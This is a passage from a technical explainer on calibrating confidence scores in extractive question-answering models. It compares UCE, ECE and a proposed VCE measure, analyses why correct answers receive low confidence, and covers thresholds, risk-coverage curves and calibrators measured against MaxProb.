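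### How lowering UCE can harm confidence

Suppose a developer chooses the temperature that minimises UCE. In the first row of the table, the model's confidence is 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time. Reducing normalised entropy to the error rate of 0.10 requires a temperature of about 0.5, which raises the confidence to 0.99 and makes the model overconfident by 0.09.

In the fourth row, normalised entropy has to rise from 0.12 to 0.50. A higher temperature could do this if the other 382 positions had tiny probabilities instead of exactly 0. But it would have to move almost a third of the total probability to those positions, which would lower the top answer's confidence to 0.34 even though the answer would still be right half the time.

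The conflict also appears in real data. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, trained models to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from pulse signals recorded at the wrist. For one model with dropout, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.087 to 0.078 and the negative log-likelihood from 1.053 to 0.691, but raised the UCE from 0.055 to 0.158. A second model showed the same pattern, and its UCE rose from 0.046 to 0.143.

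Bench and colleagues had only two classes, so they halved the normalised entropy to make its maximum 0.5, the error rate of a guess. This corrects the score for a guess but not for more confident predictions. At a calibrated confidence of 0.9, the halved entropy is 0.23, more than twice the error rate of 0.1.

Overconfidence can even lower the UCE. If a model's confidence is 0.97 but it is right only 90% of the time, its halved entropy is 0.097 and its UCE is just 0.003. Correcting the confidence to 0.9 raises the UCE to 0.13. Something similar probably happened with the heart-rhythm models, which were overconfident before scaling.

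The 2020 follow-up had found such a conflict on photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling reduced one model's class-averaged ECE from 2.37 to 1.47 points but increased its class-averaged UCE from 2.07 to 3.47. Laves and colleagues suggested that scaling can slightly harm a model that is already well calibrated, and recommended a larger calibration set or no scaling. But the ECE improved on the same images, so the mismatch between entropy and the error rate is a more likely explanation.

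UCE and ECE are sometimes lowest at the same temperature. *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* (Wolf, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 10 on a model that assigns each pixel of a road scene to one of 19 classes. Averaged over the classes, both measures were lowest at 0.4. A developer cannot know in advance whether the two measures will be lowest at the same temperature, so it is safer to choose the temperature using the likelihood or the Brier score.

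### A test with perfectly calibrated predictions

In *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, Thompson and Desai (2026) tested UCE on simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction. For each example, they drew a random set of probabilities for three or ten classes, then drew the true class using those probabilities. A class with a probability of 0.7 was therefore the true class 70% of the time.

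A good measure of calibration should approach zero on such data as the number of examples grows. ECE did so as the sample increased from ten thousand to ten million, but UCE levelled off above zero, so a larger test set cannot remove the problem. This pattern held with both equal-width and equal-size bins, whether or not one class was much more common than the others.

Thompson and Desai proposed variation calibration error (VCE) as an alternative. It compares one entropy with another instead of comparing an entropy with an error rate:

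1. Sort the examples into bins by normalised entropy.
2. List each example's probabilities from largest to smallest, and average them by rank within each bin.
3. Count how often the true class was the model's first choice, second choice and so on.
4. Calculate the normalised entropy of the average probabilities and of the observed shares.
5. Take the absolute difference in each bin and average it over the bins, weighted by the number of examples.

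Suppose a bin contains 100 examples, each with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true class is the model's first choice 70 times, its second choice 20 times and its third choice 10 times. The predicted and observed entropies are both 0.73, so the VCE is 0. The UCE is 0.43, the difference between the entropy of 0.73 and the error rate of 0.30.

VCE also approached zero in the simulations. Thompson and Desai left a theoretical explanation for future work. The basic reason is that if the probabilities are correct, the observed share for each rank approaches the average predicted probability as the bin fills up, so their entropies also converge.

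However, a VCE of 0 does not guarantee good calibration, because entropy does not depend on which probability belongs to which rank. If the model's first choice in the example were correct 20 times and its second choice 70 times, the observed entropy would still be 0.73. The VCE would be 0 even though the model had a confidence of 0.7 and was right only 20% of the time. A developer who uses VCE should therefore also report ECE.

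VCE is also harder to apply to extractive question answering. It requires the rank of the correct answer, but a question may have several acceptable spans or none. With thousands of candidate spans, a bin of 100 questions is far too small to estimate how often the correct answer falls at each rank.

Harris, Bench and colleagues (July 2026) consider VCE a more useful indicator and write that it is unclear why entropy and the error rate should be equal. Their *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, written for makers and users of medical sensors, takes its evidence from the same simulations, and Thompson is a co-author, so it is not an independent test.

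### The case for UCE and entropy

UCE remains in use. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) calls it more refined than confidence-based measures, and Jeong and colleagues used it for conversational question answering (discussed in a later section). UCE is attractive mainly because entropy takes every option into account. Harris and colleagues add that UCE is less sensitive to the number of bins than a related measure that checks each class separately, and that it ranks models more consistently.

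Laves and colleagues also defended UCE with the example of a model that always gives two equally common classes a probability of 0.5 each. These probabilities have an ECE of 0, like the constant scores in the previous section, but a UCE of 0.50. Since the probabilities are correct, this result mixes a test of calibration with a test of usefulness. The supposed advantage also disappears if a developer halves the entropy, as Bench and colleagues did, because the UCE is then 0 too.

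Entropy may also help to detect unfamiliar inputs. In the 2020 follow-up, Laves and colleagues gradually replaced the familiar images in batches of 100 with images from another dataset. For some models, the average entropy stopped rising once more than half the images were unfamiliar, but after temperature scaling it continued to rise. This shows that entropy can be used to detect a change in a whole batch, but deciding whether to trust a single answer is harder.

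Entropy can also rank answers well even when its values do not match error rates. When a question has two candidate answers, entropy gives the same ranking as the top probability, because entropy falls as the top probability rises, but the rankings can differ when there are more candidates. Suppose one question has two candidates at 0.5 each, and another has one candidate at 0.6 and 40 at 0.01 each. If these probabilities are correct, the top candidate for the second question is more likely to be right, even though the entropy for that question is about three times as high.

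If all the probabilities are correct, the top probability is the chance that the answer is right, so entropy cannot rank answers better. Real models are rarely so well calibrated, so the spread of the remaining probability may contain extra information, but checking this requires labelled data.

### Using entropy in practice

A developer who wants to use entropy only to decide which answers to withhold can ignore UCE and calculate the AUROC, treating lower entropy as higher confidence. The developer should also calculate the AUROC for the top probability on the same answers. If entropy does no better, the developer can use the top probability, which is simpler.

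Entropy is worth testing both with and without the division by log C. The division leaves the ranking unchanged if every question has the same number of candidates, but can change it when passages differ in length. Temperature can also change the ranking. In the road-scene study by Wolf and colleagues, entropy ranked predictions best at a temperature of 0.9, while UCE was lowest at 0.4. Minimising UCE is therefore not a reliable way to improve the ranking.

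If users or other programs need an error rate, the developer can estimate one from held-out answers marked right or wrong. Isotonic regression, which Bench and colleagues used to correct probabilities, also works here. It fits a step function to the labels by minimizing squared error, without letting the estimated error rate fall as entropy rises. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers in each row.

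| Normalised entropy | Share wrong | Fitted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The share of wrong answers falls slightly between the second and third rows, so the method gives both rows their average, 0.28. Entropy has a UCE of 0.18 on these answers, but it separates the safest group from the riskiest well. Subtracting the fitted error rate from 1 gives a confidence, which the developer can test with ECE and the Brier score on new answers.

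With few labels, the fitted function's steps can follow chance variation, and a small group at either end may get an estimated error rate of exactly 0 or 1. Wider groups reduce this risk. The developer should also refit the function after changing the candidate list, the temperature or the number of dropout runs, because each of these can change an answer's entropy without changing whether it is correct.

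## Why correct answers receive low confidence or high uncertainty

A system that withholds low-scoring answers will lose some correct ones even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If 100 answers each have a confidence of 0.3, calibration means that 30 are correct, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects all 100. A false rejection (a correct answer that the system withholds because of its score) therefore doesn't prove miscalibration.

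With calibrated confidence, the expected number of false rejections is the sum of the confidences below the threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is again 0.5.

| Confidence | Answers rejected | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 23 |

The number of rejected answers that are correct varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √Σ p(1 − p), about 4 here. A count of 25 is consistent with calibrated scores, but a count of 45 means the scores are too low.

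A calibrated score can still be improved, as with model A's constant score earlier. A score that distinguished the six correct answers from the other 14 at 0.3 would give those six higher confidence.

The sum does not work for normalised entropy, which is not an error rate. A developer who uses entropy has to convert it into an estimated error rate first, as in the previous section, and then subtract that rate from 1.

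### Different versions of the same answer

One common reason for a low score is that the model divides its probability among several versions of the correct answer. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) gives an example from BERT. The question asks for the first point of the Reformation, and the answer, "Christ and His salvation", appears in quotation marks in the passage. The table shows the probabilities from a model trained the usual way and from one also trained to score whole spans directly.

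| Span | Usual training | With whole-span training |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase and closing quotation mark | 0.597 | 0.047 |
| Phrase alone | 0.354 | 0.718 |
| Phrase and both quotation marks | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Phrase and opening quotation mark | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Total | 0.972 | 0.905 |

SQuAD's scoring rules ignore punctuation, so all four spans count as the same correct answer. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would reject the first model's answer even though the model put 97% of its probability on versions of it. With whole-span training, the probability in this example was still split among the spans, but less evenly.

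Rajpurkar and colleagues told crowdworkers to highlight the shortest span that answered the question, but the workers still often disagreed about which words to include. Training on their answers encourages a model to spread its probability over several versions of the same answer.

Many other high-ranking spans share the top answer's first or last word. Fajcik and colleagues found that, of the spans BERT ranked second to fifth on SQuAD, about 44% started at the same word as the top span and about 46% ended at the same word.

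If a model treats the start and end of an answer span as independent, the entropy of the span is the sum of their entropies, as *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) explains. Suppose two starts are equally likely and so are two ends. Each boundary has an entropy of 0.69, so the span has an entropy of 1.39. Each of the four possible spans gets a probability of only 0.25, even if all four are acceptable.

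A correct answer can also receive low confidence when the same words appear in several places. In one SQuAD passage, the answer "Death Wish Coffee" occurs twice, and a model can split its probability between the two mentions even though both give the user the same answer. Systems often split long documents into overlapping windows. If a system puts the candidates from all the windows into one softmax, a single mention in an overlap can appear as two candidates and have its probability split between them.

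### Questions with several valid answers

Some questions have several correct answers that mean different things. Suppose the question is "What else did they do?" and the passage lists four things a band did. A model that gives each of them a probability of 0.24 is almost certain to answer correctly, but its confidence is 0.24.

Questions with several answers are common in conversations. In a sample of 100 questions from QuAC, Choi and colleagues found that 11 asked for anything else on a subject, such as "What other acting did he do?". Questions with several answers were more frequent early in a conversation, because students began with general questions and became more specific. Jeong and colleagues' system discarded a correct answer to a "What else" question because the answer had high uncertainty.

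A vague question can have a similar effect. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish doubt about what a question means from doubt about its answer:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | meaning) × P(meaning | question)

Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings with different answers, and the model is 90% sure of the answer to each. Each answer then gets a confidence of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This low confidence is justified because the user probably had only one meaning in mind. By contrast, if the question is "What else did they do?", any of the answers would satisfy the user.

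Detecting ambiguity automatically is hard. The best method Cole and colleagues tried correctly classified 58% of questions as ambiguous or unambiguous, while labeling every question ambiguous would have been correct for 53%.

The clearest measurement of how several valid answers affect confidence comes from generative models. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. Most questions use a fixed template, such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two years, where a wider range of years allows more correct answers.

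The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Confidence is the agreement among the model's answers over repeated attempts at the same question.

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 |

The model was overconfident by about 3 points on questions with one correct answer and underconfident by about 26 points on questions with six. Questions with more correct answers were easier, but the model's confidence fell because its attempts were split among those answers. For example, if a user asks for an over-the-counter headache drug, 20 attempts might produce ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen six times and a wrong answer twice. Acetaminophen then gets a confidence of 0.3, although 90% of the attempts were correct.

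When a question has several correct answers, larger models can lose more confidence because they have learned more of those answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, confidence fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Cole and colleagues nevertheless found that agreement between repeated answers was the most reliable score for ambiguous questions. The two results are compatible because low agreement is a useful warning when the user wants one particular answer, but misleading when any of several will do.

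The confidence a model states in words depends less on the number of valid answers. On MACE it fell only from 94.8% to 92.3%, but it was far too high throughout. Hedged wording can also lower the score of a correct answer. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which phrases such as "I think" led to a low score, although the model gave the same correct answer on every attempt.

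Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the most frequent one. On the full mixture of questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.767, slightly higher than the 0.753 for agreement.

The method does not transfer directly to extractive models. When Wang and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to sum to one before adding them all, every question got the same score and the AUROC fell to 0.50. A softmax over spans always sums to one, so an extractive system would have the same problem. It could add only the probabilities of spans above some minimum, but these spans may include wrong answers. When asked for the name of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, BERT gave 0.32 to "little boy" and 0.24 to "fat man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Adding these two probabilities would hide the model's uncertainty about which answer is correct.

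### Long passages

A correct answer can receive lower confidence in a longer passage because the probability is spread over more spans. A passage of 100 words has 5,050 possible spans, while one of 400 words, about the average length of a QuAC section, has 80,200. Each extra span may have a tiny probability, but together they can take a noticeable share of the total.

Suppose the correct answer is one word whose start and end logits are both 8, and every other word has logits of 0. The table gives the product of the start and end probabilities.

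| Passage length | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 400 words | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The logits are the same in both passages, but the confidence is lower in the longer one. A higher temperature makes the difference much larger. Real models usually give most words much lower logits than the strongest candidates, so the effect is likely smaller in practice. Limiting the softmax to the best few spans removes most of the effect.

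Passage length helps predict whether an answer is correct. Kamath and colleagues used it as an input to their calibrator, a small model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. With all its inputs, the calibrator let the system answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy. Removing passage length lowered this to 51.7%, while removing answer length lowered it only to 55.7%. The number of competing spans may not fully explain this, because passage length also differs between datasets and so helps identify unfamiliar questions.

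### Dropout runs that disagree about a boundary

With Monte Carlo dropout, the runs may agree on the answer but disagree about where it begins. Suppose "the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough" are both correct. Half the runs give 0.9 to the span that starts at "the" and 0.1 to the span that starts at "monsoon", and the other half do the reverse. Each span then averages only 0.5, and its score varies widely between runs. Merging the two spans gives a score of 1.0 in every run.

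| Score | Separate spans | Merged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the answer | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Average entropy of the single runs | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the average (predictive entropy) | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Mutual information | 0.37 | 0.00 |

All the uncertainty in this example comes from the word "the". The mutual information of 0.37 would normally be a sign that the model has seen too little similar data, but here it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

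The entropy of the average can never be lower than the average entropy. Since p̄ is the average of the runs' distributions pₙ, the difference between the two entropies is

H(p̄) − (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ) = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_c pₙ(c) log(pₙ(c) / p̄(c))

For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1. Setting x = p̄(c)/pₙ(c) and reversing the signs gives

pₙ(c) log(pₙ(c) / p̄(c)) ≥ pₙ(c) − p̄(c)

Both distributions sum to one, so the right-hand side sums to 0 over all candidates. (When pₙ(c) = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is at most 0, so the inequality still holds.) Each run therefore contributes at least 0, and the total is 0 only if all the runs give the same probabilities.

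Wu and Gales (2021) point out in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an averaged prediction cannot be more confident than its members are on average. In the example, every run has a top probability of 0.9, but the averaged distribution has a top probability of 0.5. In theory and in tests on images, they found that averaging calibrated models lowers confidence and leaves the combined prediction poorly calibrated. They studied separately trained models, but the limit on confidence also applies to dropout runs.

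The extra doubt can be useful when runs choose answers with different meanings. A developer can keep that doubt but remove disagreement about span boundaries by merging equivalent spans within each run before computing any scores. Merging after averaging gives the same mean probability and predictive entropy, but it cannot correct the variance or the mutual information.

### Underconfident answers examined by hand

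Kamath and colleagues looked for causes by reading 100 of the lowest-scoring correct answers that their system had withheld on each of two unfamiliar datasets. They had analyzed overconfident errors in the same way. The calibrator produced the low scores, so they do not necessarily reflect BERT's own probabilities.

On TriviaQA, the calibrator had trained on SQuAD and on news articles from NewsQA. The main findings were:

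- In 45% of the cases, the reader had to connect expressions that refer to the same thing across long distances, sometimes including the article's title. The training passages had no titles and no reference chains as long.
- In 25%, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer. TriviaQA's creators paired questions with passages automatically, so a passage can contain the right words without supporting them as the answer.
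- In 16%, the text used phrases that would be unusual in the training data, such as "said bye bye" for "banned".

The 45% and 16% groups suggest weaknesses that better training data might fix. The 25% group is different because a careful person given the same passage would also hesitate.

In HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require several facts, 65% of the sampled answers were the only span in the passage that could plausibly answer the question. If a question asks for a year and the passage mentions only one, a model can pick it without understanding the rest. Kamath and colleagues consider the low confidence justified in these cases.

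A model may guess the right answer by picking the only year in the passage. Whether such a guess should receive low confidence depends on what the score is meant to measure. If guesses of this kind are right 90% of the time, a score that predicts correctness should be about 0.9, however the model found the answers. If the score is meant to show whether the passage supports the answer, a low value makes sense. A low value is also safer when the questions may change, because this way of guessing fails if the passage mentions two years or does not answer the question.

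Adding a plausible wrong answer to the passage can show whether a model's answer depends on there being no plausible alternative. The Adversarial SQuAD dataset does this by adding sentences that distract models without changing the correct answer. In tests by Fajcik and colleagues, BERT's exact-match accuracy was 81.3% on ordinary SQuAD and 47.0% on the adversarial version. The adversarial figure is pessimistic because the test tries several distracting sentences per question and counts only the worst result.

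### Finding the cause of false rejections

A developer can separate bad scores from deserved doubt with a few hundred labelled answers:

1. Check the labels of the rejected answers by hand, and compare the number of correct ones with the sum of their confidences.
2. Merge candidate spans that give the same answer, and add their probabilities. With dropout, do this in each run.
3. Recalculate the score of every answer, including the wrong ones, without changing which answer the system returns.
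4. Choose a new threshold that rejects as many answers as before, and count the false rejections again.
5. Read a sample of the remaining false rejections and sort them by cause.

Step 3 includes the wrong answers because merging can raise their scores too. Step 4 keeps the number of rejections fixed because otherwise any change that raised all the scores would appear to help.

Suppose a system rejects 60 of 200 answers. Their confidences add up to 18, so about 18 should be correct, but 30 are, which is more than three standard deviations higher. After merging, the 60 lowest-scoring answers have confidences that add up to 20, and 22 of them are correct. The system now keeps eight more correct answers and rejects eight more wrong ones. The 22 remaining false rejections are close to the 20 expected from calibrated confidences.

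The rule for merging spans has to be strict. Spans that differ only in capital letters, punctuation or articles are usually safe to combine, but overlap alone is not enough. Fajcik and colleagues show a passage about Amazon wildlife in which BERT gave 0.28 to the correct answer, "2,000", 0.35 to a wrong one, "427", and 0.37 to the span running from one number to the other. Because that span overlaps both numbers, a rule that merged all overlapping spans would treat 2,000 and 427 as the same answer.

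Fajcik and colleagues also tested merging spans with identical text among the 100 best candidates and choosing the answer by the merged probabilities. This changed exact-match accuracy on SQuAD by between −0.56 and +0.07 points for BERT and a related model, ALBERT. Merging did little for accuracy, which is a reason to use it only for the confidence score. Fajcik and colleagues did not measure how merging affects calibration, so a developer has to test that separately.

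The remaining false rejections call for different responses:

| What the developer finds | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Other high-scoring spans also answer the question | Show several answers, or score them as a group |
| The passage refers back to a distant name or title | Add the title to the passage, or train on longer references |
| The wording is unlike the training data | Add similar text when training the model or calibrator |
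| The passage does not support the answer | Keep the low score and search for a better passage |
| The answer is the only plausible span | Test it with a rival in the passage before raising the score |

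## Setting a threshold and withholding doubtful answers

Selective answering means showing an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold and withholding it otherwise. Raising the threshold usually withholds more wrong answers, but also more correct ones. To choose a threshold, a developer has to measure both effects and decide how much it matters to show a wrong answer or withhold a correct one.

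### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers with these invented scores:

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | no |
| 5 | 0.70 | yes |
| 6 | 0.60 | yes |
| 7 | 0.50 | no |
| 8 | 0.40 | yes |
| 9 | 0.30 | no |
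| 10 | 0.20 | no |

Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers withheld | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.35 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 25% |

Lowering the threshold usually raises the risk, but lowering it from 0.75 to 0.55 here reduces the risk because both added answers are correct.

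A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. The area under the curve is the average risk, so lower is better. For the ten answers, it is about 0.19. A perfect ranking would put the six correct answers first and give 0.11, while a random order would give 0.40 on average. The area includes levels of coverage that a developer would never use, so many papers also report the highest coverage at a fixed accuracy. In the example, coverage at 80% accuracy is 60%.

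Both measures depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the quality of its scores. A strict target can leave very little coverage even when the model is fairly accurate. *Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that answers questions about videos with sound. The model was right on more than 77% of all questions, but it could answer only about 14% of them while keeping its error rate at 1%.

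### The cost rule

If a developer can compare the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of no answer, the threshold follows from the two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs w, a withheld answer costs h and a correct answer costs nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, showing it costs (1 − p) × w on average. The system should therefore show the answer when

1 − p < h / w

For example, if one wrong answer is as bad as four withheld ones, h/w is 0.25 and the system should show answers with a confidence above 0.75. In the example above, this threshold gives one wrong answer and six withheld ones, for a total penalty of 4 + 6 = 10. The threshold of 0.55 would have given a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, because the answers at 0.70 and 0.60 were both correct. With so few answers this could easily be chance, but on a large labelled set it would suggest that the confidences are too low.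 The developer could then recalibrate them or choose the threshold with the lowest total penalty.

The cost rule limits each answer's chance of error, while a risk target limits the average over all the answers shown. Suppose half of a system's answers have a 5% chance of being wrong and the other half a 35% chance. Showing them all meets a risk target of 20%, but with h/w = 0.20 the cost rule would withhold the second half, because each of those answers does more expected harm than no answer.

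### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

The cost rule works only if a given confidence corresponds to the same chance of being correct for every kind of question. To test what happens when it does not, Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from either NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA or Natural Questions. They scored the answers by exact match.

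As described earlier, answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets. In an equal mix of the two groups, about 63% of the answers at that score would be right, so MaxProb looks well calibrated on the mixture. Under the cost rule with h/w = 0.4, the system would show the SQuAD answers and withhold the others, but a single MaxProb threshold can't separate them because they have the same score.

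Tran and colleagues prove that ranking answers by MaxProb gives the lowest possible risk at every level of coverage if MaxProb equals the true chance that the answer is correct for each individual input. Ordinary calibration requires this equality only on average over all inputs with the same score, so a method that can tell those inputs apart could still do better.

Kamath and colleagues tried two such methods. The first was Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs, using either the mean or the variance of the chosen answer's probability. The second was a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether BERT's answer is correct. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one other dataset, always different from the unfamiliar one used in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 ways to choose the other training dataset and the unfamiliar test dataset.

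| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under the curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance (negative) | 24.5% | 15.4% | 28.1 |
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
| Dropout mean | 57.5% | 29.6% | 18.4 |
| Calibrator with dropout features, SQuAD and another dataset | 60.0% | 35.0% | 17.3 |
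| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

The last row is calculated from BERT's average accuracy on the mixtures, 59.9%. A perfect confidence score would rank all the correct answers above the wrong ones. The system could then give all the correct answers and add wrong ones until accuracy fell to 80%, for a coverage of 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%.

These figures also show how many correct answers each method withholds. At 80% accuracy, MaxProb answers 48.2 of every 100 questions, so it gives 48.2 × 0.8 = 38.6 correct answers and withholds about 21 more. The calibrator with dropout features withholds about 12 correct answers, and the variance method withholds about 40. Variance does badly because runs can agree on an answer even when they all assign it a low probability.

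Without dropout, the calibrator's extra coverage comes almost entirely from familiar questions. The next table breaks down 100 questions, 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar, at an overall accuracy of about 80%, using figures calculated from the published averages.

| | MaxProb | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions answered | 30 | 38 |
| Unfamiliar questions answered | 19 | 18 |
| Accuracy on answered SQuAD questions | 92% | 89% |
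| Accuracy on answered unfamiliar questions | 58% | 60% |

The calibrator gives answers to unfamiliar questions lower confidence, so the threshold can keep more of the SQuAD answers. But people who ask unfamiliar questions gain little, because about 40% of the answers they see are still wrong, even though the system as a whole meets its 80% accuracy target.

### What the calibrator learns from

The calibrator is a random forest, which combines the predictions of a collection of decision trees. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five highest span probabilities. The version with dropout uses averaged probabilities and adds the variance as an eighth input.

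Kamath and colleagues trained their calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, each labelled by whether BERT answered it correctly. They used another 400 from each to choose its settings. The SQuAD questions were not in BERT's training data, which matters because a model makes unusually few mistakes on questions it was trained on.

Removing all five probabilities cut coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%, but removing only the highest one cut it to 55.5%. The other four evidently contain much of the same information, since a high second probability means that the first cannot be close to 1. Adding the length of the question or the number of words it shares with the passage did not help. These features may indicate an easier question on one dataset and a harder one on another. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a long SQuAD question offers more words to match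 with the passage, while a long HotpotQA question may combine two requirements.

They also trained the same kind of model, with the same inputs, to recognise whether a question came from SQuAD. Using its output as the confidence score gave a coverage of 37.9%, about ten points below MaxProb, so recognising unfamiliar questions is not enough to decide which answers to withhold.

The choice of extra training data matters too. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from web pages, helped each other most. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because its questions require combining facts.

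A developer could instead use the extra questions to train BERT itself. Adding 2,000 of them to its training data raised MaxProb's coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.8%, less than the calibrator's 56.1%. Using dropout with both nearly closed the gap, with coverage of 59.6% for the retrained model's dropout mean and 60.0% for the calibrator with dropout features. At 90% accuracy the calibrator's lead was larger, 35.0% to 30.4%.

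Retraining BERT and using MaxProb did better than a calibrator when the extra questions came from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions, which reversed the earlier order. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 16.4 with retraining and 17.9 with the calibrator. A developer who can label questions like those users ask should therefore try training the main model on them first.

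### Giving the calibrator the question and passage

A calibrator that takes only seven numbers as input has almost no information about the content of the question. Zhang and colleagues added a representation of the question and passage, which they made by averaging the token vectors from the question-answering model's last layer into one vector of 768 numbers. They also translated the passage into French or German and back, which changes some of the wording, and added the average vector for the new version.

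Their calibrators used gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows coverage at 80% accuracy for calibrators trained on two datasets and tested on four others. Here, the calibrator inputs from Kamath and colleagues include dropout features.

| Inputs | Trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA | Trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
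| Model score alone (MaxProb) | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| Inputs from Kamath and colleagues | 39.7% | 51.5% |
| Question-and-passage vector | 41.6% | 54.3% |
| Both | 42.7% | 56.5% |
| Both, plus the back-translated passage | 43.9% | 57.6% |

The vector's gains over the earlier inputs were consistent but modest. They were much larger on Adversarial SQuAD, but only if the calibrator had trained on similar examples. The vector raised coverage from 25.4% to 35.6% with that training, but only from 24.7% to 25.3% when the calibrator had trained on ordinary datasets. The calibrator may have learned to recognise Adversarial SQuAD's distracting sentences, which would not help it with other kinds of error.

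The vector may also work partly by indicating which dataset a question comes from. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the vectors for SQuAD and HotpotQA questions, the two datasets were almost separate, but correct and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. Knowing the dataset is useful when accuracy differs between datasets, as it does here, but it gives little help in deciding which questions to answer within a single dataset.

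The comparison with MaxProb needs some care because Zhang and colleagues describe their MaxProb score as the sum of the start and end logits, without a softmax. In their test of a system that first retrieves passages, most of the improvement came from the softmax. Coverage rose from 10.4% with raw scores to 28.9% with the same scores normalised into probabilities, and to 30.5% when the new vectors were added.

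*Towards Confident Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021) describes another calibrator, *Mr.C*, which uses information from inside the model in a different way. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Mr.C improved the area-based measure of selective answering by up to 4 points, with gains when a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 answered Natural Questions.

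### Whether anything reliably beats MaxProb

In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) compared MaxProb on 17 datasets with dropout, several calibrators and a change to training called label smoothing. The tasks were question answering, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting duplicate questions or sentences. No method beat MaxProb consistently and by a considerable margin across familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial data.

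The alternatives compare more favourably on question answering alone. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, in percent, for BERT trained on SQuAD.

| Confidence score | SQuAD | Five unfamiliar datasets | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.7 | 46.7 | 33.7 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.0 | 44.4 | 33.1 |
| Calibrator with seven inputs | 6.2 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| Calibrator that reads the full text | 14.7 | 60.3 | 47.9 |

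Dropout and the seven-input calibrator were slightly better than MaxProb in every column. The paper's summary that all the methods do worse than MaxProb on adversarial data fits the other tasks better. On duplicate questions, for example, dropout did worse than MaxProb on adversarial data, raising the area from 60.9 to 62.5. Varshney and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the confidence worse when most of the individual runs are wrong.

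Two design differences explain much of the apparent conflict with Kamath and colleagues. First, Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data, which had also reduced the benefit in the earlier study. Second, they evaluated each dataset separately. Kamath and colleagues found that their calibrator had almost no advantage when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. It helps mainly in comparing answers across the two groups, which testing one dataset at a time cannot measure.

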